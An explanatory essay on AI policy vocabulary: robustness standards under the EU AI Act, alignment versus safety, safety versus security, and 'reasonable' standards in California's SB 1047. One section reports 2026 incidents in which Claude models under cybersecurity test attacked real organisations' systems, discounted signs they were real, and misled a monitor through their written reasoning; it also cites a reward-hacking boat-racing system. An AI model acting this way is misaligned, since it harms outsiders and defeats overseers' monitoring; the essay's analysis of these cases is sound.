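The robustness standard has had a less orderly history. In February 2026, according to ETUC, Group 4 was about to send the Commission prEN 18229-2, a draft covering both accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency, and its list of major projects had no part on accuracy or robustness. The entry for Part 5 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* says that a separate project on robustness began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for Part 4, on accuracy. DIN's catalogue is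 not fully up to date, because it still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

DIN's entry for Part 5 doesn't offer a draft, so providers can't yet look up what they must show about robustness to be presumed compliant. The Joint Research Centre expected the standard to set criteria for choosing safeguards and specify the conditions for measuring robustness, but not to prescribe one measure for every system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's provisions on robustness are still not specific enough. Work on the standard meant to supply the detail has since restarted under a new number.

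Until it appears, the most detailed guidance is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, though following the series doesn't bring the presumption of compliance. Part 1 gives background on existing methods. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a technical report in December 2023, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network keeps a property for every input in a defined region. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists its European adoption as still in development. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft with the Austrian speakers, and was open for voting until 27 April 2026.

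Under Part 3, the provider defines the conditions in which the tool is meant to work, lists the disturbances it should withstand, and sets a threshold before testing. Suppose the provider allows accuracy to fall by less than five percentage points. If the tool is right on 95% of clear CVs and 91% of blurred ones, it counts as robust to blurring. If it is right on only 80% of Austrian CVs, it isn't robust to the change to Austrian CVs. ISO/IEC leave the threshold to the provider, who has to justify it. They also accept organisational solutions, so a tool that reliably recognises an unfamiliar CV and passes it to a recruiter can count as robust even if it can't read the CV.

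The clearest difference between ISO/IEC's Part 3 and the AI Act is that Part 3 counts resistance to attacks as part of robustness ("In-domain robustness includes adversarial robustness"), whereas Article 15 of the Act puts it under cybersecurity. Part 3's method is to set the largest permitted change to the input, apply attacks within that limit, and count how often the network gives a wrong answer.

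### A test result under the wrong heading

Suppose the hiring tool's provider follows Part 3 and receives a robustness report with two results. Random typing errors changed the tool's decision on 0.5% of CVs. When software searched for the most damaging errors of the same size, the decision changed on 30%. The first figure belongs under robustness in the AI Act and the second under cybersecurity, although the report labels both "robustness".

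If a compliance officer copies the 0.5% into the cybersecurity file, the tool will appear almost immune to manipulation, even though manipulation can change nearly a third of its decisions. The opposite mistake is less serious but still possible. Suppose the provider retrains the tool with the min-max objective, and the search then changes the decision on only 4% of CVs. Accidental typing errors of the same size are unlikely to change more decisions than a thorough search does, so this result supports a claim about robustness to typing errors. But the search never included the word "Matura", so the tool may still reject Austrian applicants as often as before.

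A compliance checklist can reduce this danger by asking about each duty separately. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), written for providers of tools like this one, has one question on which indicators and thresholds the provider used for cybersecurity and another on what limits the system's robustness. A provider with only one test would find it hard to answer both.

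The cybersecurity draft's definitions could also cause confusion. Its scope describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and ISO/IEC's wording is similar. The draft's formal definition doesn't mention design and covers any input with a small change from the expected one that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. An honest applicant's typing error could meet that definition, so a provider might count a test with accidental errors as adversarial testing. The draft's section on what the attacker knows should prevent this, since a random error has no attacker.

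The documented differences in usage create a risk that a provider or an authority will credit a test to the wrong duty, but no such error has been documented so far. Nolte and colleagues state that they lack empirical data on how providers implement the article, and they base their argument on the legal texts and the machine-learning literature. Evidence of an error would be hard to find yet, because the high-risk rules won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

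## Alignment and safety: meeting an intention or preventing harm

AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues what people intend or value. A system is safe if it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A delivery robot that takes the fastest route, as its owner wants, and knocks down a pedestrian on the way is aligned with its owner's wishes but not safe. If its battery were flat, it would be safe but wouldn't deliver anything. People who work on AI disagree about how far alignment can substitute for safety. Economists, lawyers and investors use "alignment" in other senses.

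### Alignment outside AI

| Field | What has to match | How someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | What a system pursues and what people intend or value | Tests of its behaviour, and sometimes of its internal workings |
| Economics | An agent's incentives and the aims of the person who hired the agent | Whether the agent gains by serving those aims |
| Law | One body of rules and another | A comparison of the texts |
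| Sustainable finance | A business activity and published environmental criteria | The share of turnover that meets the criteria |

A country that wants to join the EU has to align its laws with the EU's, a process lawyers also call approximation. If the EU allows 0.01 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of fruit and the country allows 0.05, the country has to lower its limit to 0.01. Its law is then aligned on this point, whether or not farmers obey it.

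In sustainable finance, the standard for alignment is the EU's taxonomy, a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities. An activity is "taxonomy-aligned" if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, does no significant harm to the other five, and meets technical criteria and minimum social safeguards. A manufacturer that earns €50 million of its €200 million turnover from qualifying wind turbines reports that 25% of its turnover is aligned. This definition includes a test for harm, unlike many definitions of alignment in AI. But the aligned share of a software company's turnover does not measure whether its AI models follow instructions. Neither the legal nor the financial sense appears to have affected a decision about AI, so the shared wording is probably a coincidence.

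The economic sense of alignment is documented to have influenced AI research. Economists study how a principal can get an agent to do a delegated task well. Suppose an extra week's work by a sales agent would earn a shop owner €1,000, and the agent would want at least €300 to give up the week. A fixed salary gives her no reason to work it. A 20% commission pays her €200, which isn't enough. A 40% commission pays her €400, so she works the week and the owner keeps €600. The commission has aligned her incentives with the owner's, although she would still take the week off if the pay were the same.

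*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions that developers use to train AI. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, much as an ideal contract would specify the agent's pay for every action in all circumstances. Real contracts leave gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. OpenAI left a similar gap when it rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system found it could score well by circling targets without finishing the race.

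Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each reason. The counterpart to an unverifiable fact is a learning problem that no known technique can solve. They conclude that wrongly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them. Since law and custom supply many of the terms that human contracts omit, they propose research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions in the same way.

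Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison has a limit, because the sales agent has preferences of her own before anyone hires her, whereas an AI system gets its objective from its designers. But a similar conflict of interest arises once designers have trained the system on a reward that differs from what they want. The research proposal rests on this similarity, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could have made it without the word "alignment", under the title "incomplete contracts and reward design".

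### Khlaaf's argument and the lane change

The more consequential dispute is between alignment and safety. Khlaaf, whose 2023 paper also criticises the use of hardware techniques on AI, argues that AI developers have confused the two. Her argument has four steps:

1. A system requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy people's intentions or needs.
2. Value alignment requires a system's goals and behaviour to match human values. Intentions and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is a kind of system requirement.
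3. Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment, including harm from a system that does exactly what its requirements ask.
4. Evidence that a system does what people intended therefore can't show that it is safe.

She illustrates this with a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car move into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

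Some invented speeds show how the requirements can come apart. The car enters the turning lane at 10 metres a second, and a driver behind it in that lane is doing a legal 16. Ignoring her reaction time, she has to lose 6 metres a second before the gap closes, so

required braking = (difference in speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

With a gap of 12 metres, she has to brake at 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 metres per second squared, which is within the limit. With a gap of 6 metres, she has to brake at 36 ÷ 12 = 3 metres per second squared, which is over the limit. The car reaches its lane and makes the turn in both cases, so it always meets the system requirement, but it breaks the safety requirement in the second case. If it waited for a longer gap and missed the turn, it would meet only the safety requirement.

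Engineers derive the system requirement from the purpose of the journey, and the safety requirement by asking whom the manoeuvre could hurt. Khlaaf fears that developers who equate alignment with safety will skip that question, or "abdicate safety", as she puts it. She doesn't identify a developer that skipped a hazard analysis because it considered its model aligned, so this effect of equating the two is an inference.

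### When alignment includes avoiding harm

Khlaaf's second step works best if alignment means doing what the developer or user wants. Some researchers define it more broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", who include anyone its behaviour affects. The driver who has to brake hard is one of them, so by this definition the car is misaligned as well as unsafe.

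The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. These may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Under this definition, a self-driving car that cuts in to make a turn its passenger wants is aligned with the passenger's intention but misaligned with the norms of the road.

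*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher on existential risk from AI, calls these two senses intent alignment and value alignment. It traces the confusion to a change in the technology. Researchers first used "alignment" for the problem of building an AI that people could trust not to act against them, which many of their colleagues thought was imaginary. A later language model, GPT-3, could translate "apple" into French if a user gave it a list of translated fruit to continue, but it didn't reliably follow plain instructions. Training it to follow them made it a usable product, and researchers called that alignment too. A developer who now calls a model "pretty aligned" may mean only that it usually does what it is told.

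Khlaaf's reply to the broader definitions is that developers who specify that a system must avoid harm still need a risk assessment to find out how it might cause harm anyway. A self-driving car might give every road user's welfare its proper weight and still hit the car behind because its radar works badly in rain. The essay also separates an AI's goals from its abilities, and treats "assurance", or knowing whether an AI is trustworthy, as a separate and possibly harder problem. Khlaaf, writing as a safety engineer, and the essayist, who worries about human extinction, both object to developers calling a model aligned without strong evidence.

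Some alignment work is safety work, however, so Khlaaf goes too far when she says that alignment shouldn't be considered a subset of safety at all. Safety engineers regard a wrongly specified goal as a hazard, as Feakins and colleagues do in their comparison of safety cases. Nancy Leveson has written that the most serious software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. If a reward for short journeys teaches a car to cut in front of others, a developer who corrects the reward removes a source of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on misspecified rewards as hazard identification.

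*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses engineering terms that can cover both tasks. It separates "specification and validation", which defines a system's purpose, from "verification", which assesses whether the system works as specified. A car that cuts in front of other drivers because its designers rewarded only short journeys could pass verification, but it should fail validation if the designers also care about those drivers.

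The phrase "meets its requirements" is also ambiguous. Once engineers write the limit on braking into the car's specification, that limit is a requirement too, and a car that meets the whole specification won't force anyone to brake too hard. Khlaaf's distinction is then about how engineers found each requirement. Her argument still shows that alignment can't replace the search for hazards, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of work are separate.

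### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which its Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software set up around a model. The models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, arguably with good reason.

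By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its assessment. It now called the conduct misaligned, although the models had never departed from their assigned exercises, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. The two faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

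Part of the evidence came from re-running the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that its July claims about what its models believed were too strong, given that they were based on what the models said they believed.

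Both vocabularies apply to these events:

| Question | Term | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the models pursue the task as written? | System requirement, in Khlaaf's sense | Yes |
| Did they act as the developers meant them to? | Intent alignment | No, since the exercise was meant to stay inside a simulation |
| Did they give enough weight to the interests of outsiders? | Value alignment | No |
| Did the whole arrangement prevent harm to outsiders? | Safety | No |

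The first and last rows fit Khlaaf's argument closely, because systems that kept to their assigned task harmed people outside it. The instructions also had nothing like her rule about crossing lanes, because they didn't specify which machines the models could attack. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. An engineer could have required that isolation without considering the models' goals.

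But the middle rows describe behaviour that a network barrier can't correct. Anthropic names the configuration error as the immediate cause and the misaligned behaviour as a second failure, and it wants its models to behave well even when other protections fail. It has therefore strengthened its test environments and expanded its alignment training. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The models always correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the real-world rates could be very different. Still, with rates like these, a developer would need both the better model and the barrier.

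In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that is harder to attribute to a configuration error. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the model had internet access by design.

The new label came with a different emphasis in the remedies, but Anthropic attributed the change to further analysis of the transcripts, not to a new definition of alignment. It could have revised its July account in the same way if it had written "bad judgement" throughout.

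### Safety beyond the model

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, such as dangerous information. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that safety is a property of the wider system in which a model operates, including its users, their work instructions and the organisations responsible for it. He draws on system safety, the branch of engineering that Leveson helped to found, which manages hazards through organisation as well as design.

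Dobbe mainly criticizes AI researchers for mistaking reliability for safety. A reliable component isn't enough for safety, since a facial recognition system that almost never errs can help a government persecute a minority. It isn't always necessary either. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

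Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which the 2025 report used for harm from malfunctions that users don't foresee. He argues that once developers know a malfunction occurs, they can foresee the harm and are responsible for it, even if nobody wanted it to happen. On this view, asking only about intentions can hide who should have prevented an injury.

The 2026 edition defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and no longer mentions outputs. It defines reliability separately, as consistently performing an intended function. The new wording is closer to Dobbe's position, but the glossary doesn't explain the change, so his criticism may not have influenced it.

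Anthropic's investigation gives some reason to look beyond the model. One of the company's monitors would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to that reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. Testing the model and the monitor separately might not have revealed this weakness.

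Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and management chose it. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably also contributed to the model's misalignment.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because a claim about safety requires a context of use. He recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical jobs. His premise supports a narrower conclusion, that a general-purpose model can't be called safe by itself. A hospital could still use one for a single task, with staff checking each result, and assess the safety of the whole arrangement.

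Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety. They favour the broadest, the Safety Conception, which covers all work aimed at reducing harm from AI. The narrower Catastrophic Conception covers research on catastrophes from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, also narrower, covers research that applies the methods of safety engineering. They argue that treating all of AI safety as engineering would have a drawback.

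The Engineering Conception would include robustness tests but exclude philosophical work on what AI should be aligned with, theoretical arguments about whether capable agents would seek power, and proposals to license models based on how much computation their training used. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that developers could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring the excluded work. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from autonomous AI agents.

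The Engineering Conception excludes less if engineering is understood broadly. Leveson's version of engineering, which Dobbe quotes, covers political processes, managers' attitudes, and the licensing of critical systems, so a proposal to license AI models would probably qualify. An abstract argument about power-seeking probably wouldn't, even if engineers later had to control the danger it described.

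Under the Safety Conception, work called alignment counts as safety research only if it aims to prevent harm. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs therefore counts, but training it to translate a list of fruit on request doesn't, unless the researchers are trying to prevent some harm.

### Accident and attack

Engineers traditionally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues that AI researchers should keep this distinction because the two problems need different tools.

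Alice can guard against noise on the line by adding a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. In a simplified version, she sends the digits 4, 2 and 7, which add up to 13, followed by the last digit of the total, 3. If noise turns the 2 into an 8, the total becomes 19, its last digit no longer matches, and Bob detects the error. But an attacker named Eve could change the 4 to a 9, work out that the new total is 18, and replace the 3 with an 8 without Bob noticing. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that can't be calculated without a secret key.

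Khlaaf draws the line in another place. For her, safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means protecting the system from its surroundings. The two tests agree on many cases but not on all of them:

| Event | Khlaaf's test: which way does the harm go? | Lin and colleagues' test: did someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads a sign and hits a cyclist | Safety | Safety |
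| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security |
| A fraudster tricks a chatbot into writing disinformation | Safety | Security |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts misuse as a safety problem, as Khlaaf's test does. Lin and colleagues criticised the 2025 edition for using "safety" this broadly, which they thought could lead researchers and policymakers to choose the wrong protection, but they give no example of this happening. They also accept that the problems overlap, since an attacker who takes control of a car can cause a crash, and an unintended flaw can give an attacker a way in.

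The 2026 intrusions are difficult to classify by intent. The models carried out attacks, but no one at Anthropic wanted them to attack a real organisation. The intrusions were accidents for Anthropic but break-ins for the organisations, whose security staff have the same work to do whether an intruder is a criminal or a misdirected model.

German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *ānquán* can each mean safety or security, and speakers add another word when the difference matters. The German text of the AI Act uses *Sicherheitsbauteil* for a safety component and *Cybersicherheit* for cybersecurity. A Chinese or German title about AI that uses the general word may therefore cover hacking as well as accidents, and an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". This could mislead a reader who compares policies by their titles, but there seems to be no documented case in which such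 a translation changed a rule on AI.

### Two renamed institutes

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI, the AI Security Institute. A German translator could use *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* for both names. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

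Much of the institute's work continued. It had already tested models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and in 2026 it was still testing how models behave when they act on their own. It also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to IISD, a research organisation on sustainable development. That report covers malfunctions as well as attacks, so the institute still supports work on accidents despite having "security" in its name.

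In June 2025 the Department of Commerce dropped the word "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The centre kept the tasks of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also gained the task of opposing what the government considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

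In both countries, ministers announced new priorities along with the new name. The British government could have ruled out work on bias, and the American government could have opposed foreign regulation, without renaming anything. The names may have had some effect of their own, since a researcher can more easily argue that bias research belongs in an institute for safety than in one for security. Neither announcement is evidence that a project lost support because of the new name.

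## Reasonable: three tests of how much safety is enough

People who agree on what would make an AI system safer can still disagree about how much its developer must do. Laws and professional standards often set the requirement with the word "reasonable", which appears in at least three different tests. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which is a test of conduct. Auditors give reasonable assurance, which is a level of confidence in a statement. British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless the burden of doing so is grossly out of proportion to the risk. In 2024 California's legislators replaced one of these phrases with another in an AI bill, which changed what a developer would have had to show.

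### Care, assurance and practicability

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from an accident in New York harbour in 1944. A barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept him on board. Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is careless if

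B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. The man had been away for twenty-one hours, and Hand held that he should have been there during the working day. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the accident. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) lists four factors that common-law courts weigh: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. The last factor explains why the law lets people drive faster than 5 kilometres an hour, even though a limit that low would save lives. Because probabilities and losses are hard to quantify, judges rarely calculate the balance and mostly look for an obvious disproportion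 between the risk and the precautions.

Auditors use "reasonable" to describe evidence. International auditing standards define reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance, usually that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the accounts contain a serious error, and that the planned checks would miss such an error one time in four. The chance of approving wrong accounts is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. If that is too high, the auditor does more checks. The standards don't set a maximum percentage for this risk. An auditor can give reasonable assurance about the accounts of a badly run company, as long as the accounts correctly show its results.

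The leading British case on "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal ruled for his widow. It held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing that these grossly outweigh the risk. Unlike Hand's formula, this test can require a precaution even when its burden somewhat outweighs the risk, and it makes the employer prove that the precaution was excessive.

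The European Commission thought even this was too lenient. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and the Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice for adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" to this duty. The Court dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive, so the phrase stayed in British law.

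### A sensor for €3 million

Suppose a manufacturer of warehouse robots could fit its fleet with a better sensor for €3 million. Over the fleet's life, the sensor would lower the chance of a €100 million accident from 3% to 2%. This would avoid an expected (0.03 − 0.02) × €100 million = €1 million of harm.

| Test | How it applies | Must the manufacturer fit the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand formula | €3 million is more than €1 million | No |
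| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | €3 million is less than 10 × €1 million | Yes |
| Reasonable assurance | The test concerns the evidence for a statement about the robots | It gives no answer |

The factor of 10 is an assumption, since British courts have not fixed one. With a factor of 2, the manufacturer would have to spend at most €2 million, so it would not need the sensor. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that, in British regulatory guidance, the disproportion may be larger where the risk is greater, so an operator has to spend more to avoid each unit of harm from a possible disaster than from a minor hazard.

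Reasonable assurance doesn't determine whether the manufacturer should buy the sensor, because an auditor could be equally confident that the chance of an accident is 3% without it and 2% with it. The auditor's confidence matters to the decision only after someone has set a limit. If the manufacturer had to give reasonable assurance that the chance was below 2.5%, it would need the sensor, whatever the cost. The limit would come from a risk tolerance, and the assurance would only show whether the robots met it.

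### From a safety determination to reasonable assurance

Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Over six months, its drafters tried three standards for how much safety was enough.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version of the bill, which required a developer to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. In judging this, it had to leave a margin for safety and take into account later modifications by outside experts. A developer that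 could not make the determination could usually still train the model, but had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and follow a written safety protocol.

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress objected that nobody can know a model's abilities before training it. Its *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) concludes that a positive determination "appears effectively impossible". The point about timing was good, but a developer who failed to make the determination faced extra duties, not an automatic ban.

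In April the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test of reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, as the marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. By 5 June they had changed the test to whether a developer could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but it didn't specify how much confidence was enough.

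The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to test the model to qualify but could not train it until the developer had qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also calls the timing confusing, and the committee's June amendments removed the exemption.

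The committee kept "reasonable assurance" and applied it to every developer the bill covered. A developer's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". "Reasonable assurance" set how strong the evidence had to be, and "unreasonable risk" set how much risk was too much. A developer could therefore comply while accepting some risk and being somewhat unsure how large it was.

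### The Caltech letter and the change to reasonable care

Many opponents described a much stricter duty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model would cause a catastrophe. In a letter against the bill, researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) called such confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agrees, but points out that the bill at the time required only reasonable assurance and expressly did not require full certainty.

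Chamber of Progress' briefing *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also quotes the bill incompletely. It says developers had to affirm that their model "does not have a hazardous capability", but omits the words "reasonable assurance", which come just before that phrase in the bill of 5 June. Everyday usage may have encouraged such readings, because an assurance is ordinarily a promise, whereas auditors use the word to mean a degree of confidence.

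On 15 August 2024, Wiener announced further amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gave the reasons on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Models can behave unexpectedly, he wrote, and nobody can foresee every harm. The new term would emphasize testing and reducing risk, and it is the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments also listed evidence that would help show reasonable care, such as the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

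According to Brookings, the misreading "likely played a role" in the change. Calvin's first reason is consistent with that, since it addresses the complaint that developers would have to anticipate every possible use. But he doesn't mention a misreading, and courts' familiarity with "reasonable care" would have been a reason to prefer it even if every opponent had read the bill correctly. The record shows that legislators replaced the phrase partly because of its legal meaning, but we can only infer that they did so because others had misunderstood it.

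As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend of whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and the results are inconclusive. The developer can't give reasonable assurance, because the evidence doesn't justify confidence, but it may still have taken reasonable care, depending on what a careful developer would do next. A jury might think that adding safeguards was enough, or that no careful developer would have released the model. A separate clause kept part of the old approach by banning release if an unreasonable risk remained, however careful the developer had been.

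Brookings judges that the change probably made the bill less rigorous and its legal effects more certain. The argument for the new wording is that courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years and judges knew how to instruct a jury on it, although none of the old cases concerned a frontier model. California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, so developers owed a similar duty with or without the bill.

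"Reasonable assurance" is also an established legal term. American securities law requires companies to have accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances", meaning enough to satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance of safety before it licenses a reactor. In these fields, professional auditors or an expert agency judge the evidence. SB 1047 originally would have created such an agency, the Frontier Model Division, but the August amendments removed it and gave its main tasks to an existing department. Without a specialist agency to assess assurance, a standard that ordinary courts understood was probably more practical.

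The effect of the wording is hard to isolate because the same amendments also limited enforcement. California's attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for careless safety practices until harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings considers this the most significant amendment and attributes it to a request from Anthropic. Supporters of the bill accepted the compromise with some regret. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi called the bill the best light-touch one anyone was going to get, but thought the changes somewhat weakened its protections.

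### Opposition after the wording changed

Opposition continued after the phrase was removed, which suggests that the phrase was not the main obstacle. Anthropic did shift its position, telling Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden". But Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that many other critics had not changed theirs. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety instead of the states. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI complained of vague definitions and of computing thresholds that would become obsolete.

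The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade association NetChoice, criticizes another part of the amended text. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million at the "average market prices of cloud compute". NetChoice replied that cloud providers negotiate individual prices and discounts, so developers couldn't reliably calculate an average. House Science Committee Democrats argued that the tests and standards needed to apply the bill were badly underdeveloped. The Democrats' objection doesn't depend on misreading "assurance" as "guarantee", because a developer with poor tests would struggle to show even moderate confidence.

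Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care" would have answered that objection, so there is little sign that the change in wording decided the outcome.

### Whether an honest mistake is perjury

The bill's opponents and supporters also disagreed about "perjury", which in everyday speech can mean any false statement under oath. The June text required a company's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned more broadly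 of criminal and civil liability for actions beyond developers' control.

In California, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating as true something they know is false. Wiener replied to the critics that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that a wrong prediction about a model isn't either. The March version of the bill expressly protected honest errors. A developer that wrongly made a positive safety determination in good faith would have complied if it reported the error within thirty days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

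The critics had a better argument than the one they publicised, but the June text largely answered it. Under California's Penal Code, a speaker who states something without qualification, not knowing it to be true, is treated as having stated a known falsehood. An officer who swore that "this model cannot cause a catastrophe" without knowing it would run a greater risk than one who swore that "our tests found no such ability". But the June text didn't require the first statement. The officer had to certify compliance with a standard that allowed for doubt, so one who honestly described the tests and their limits faced little risk.

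Brookings also reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might threaten a company with a perjury charge, and this concern involves no misunderstanding. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and replaced certifications with "statements of compliance", which are subject to the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings expected the change to make little practical difference because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer.

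### The duty in later laws

California's next law on frontier developers, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It doesn't state how much risk is reasonable, so it avoids the choice between care and assurance. If the robot manufacturer were such a developer and its framework didn't mention the sensor, leaving the sensor out wouldn't break SB 53, but the general duty of ordinary care would still apply.

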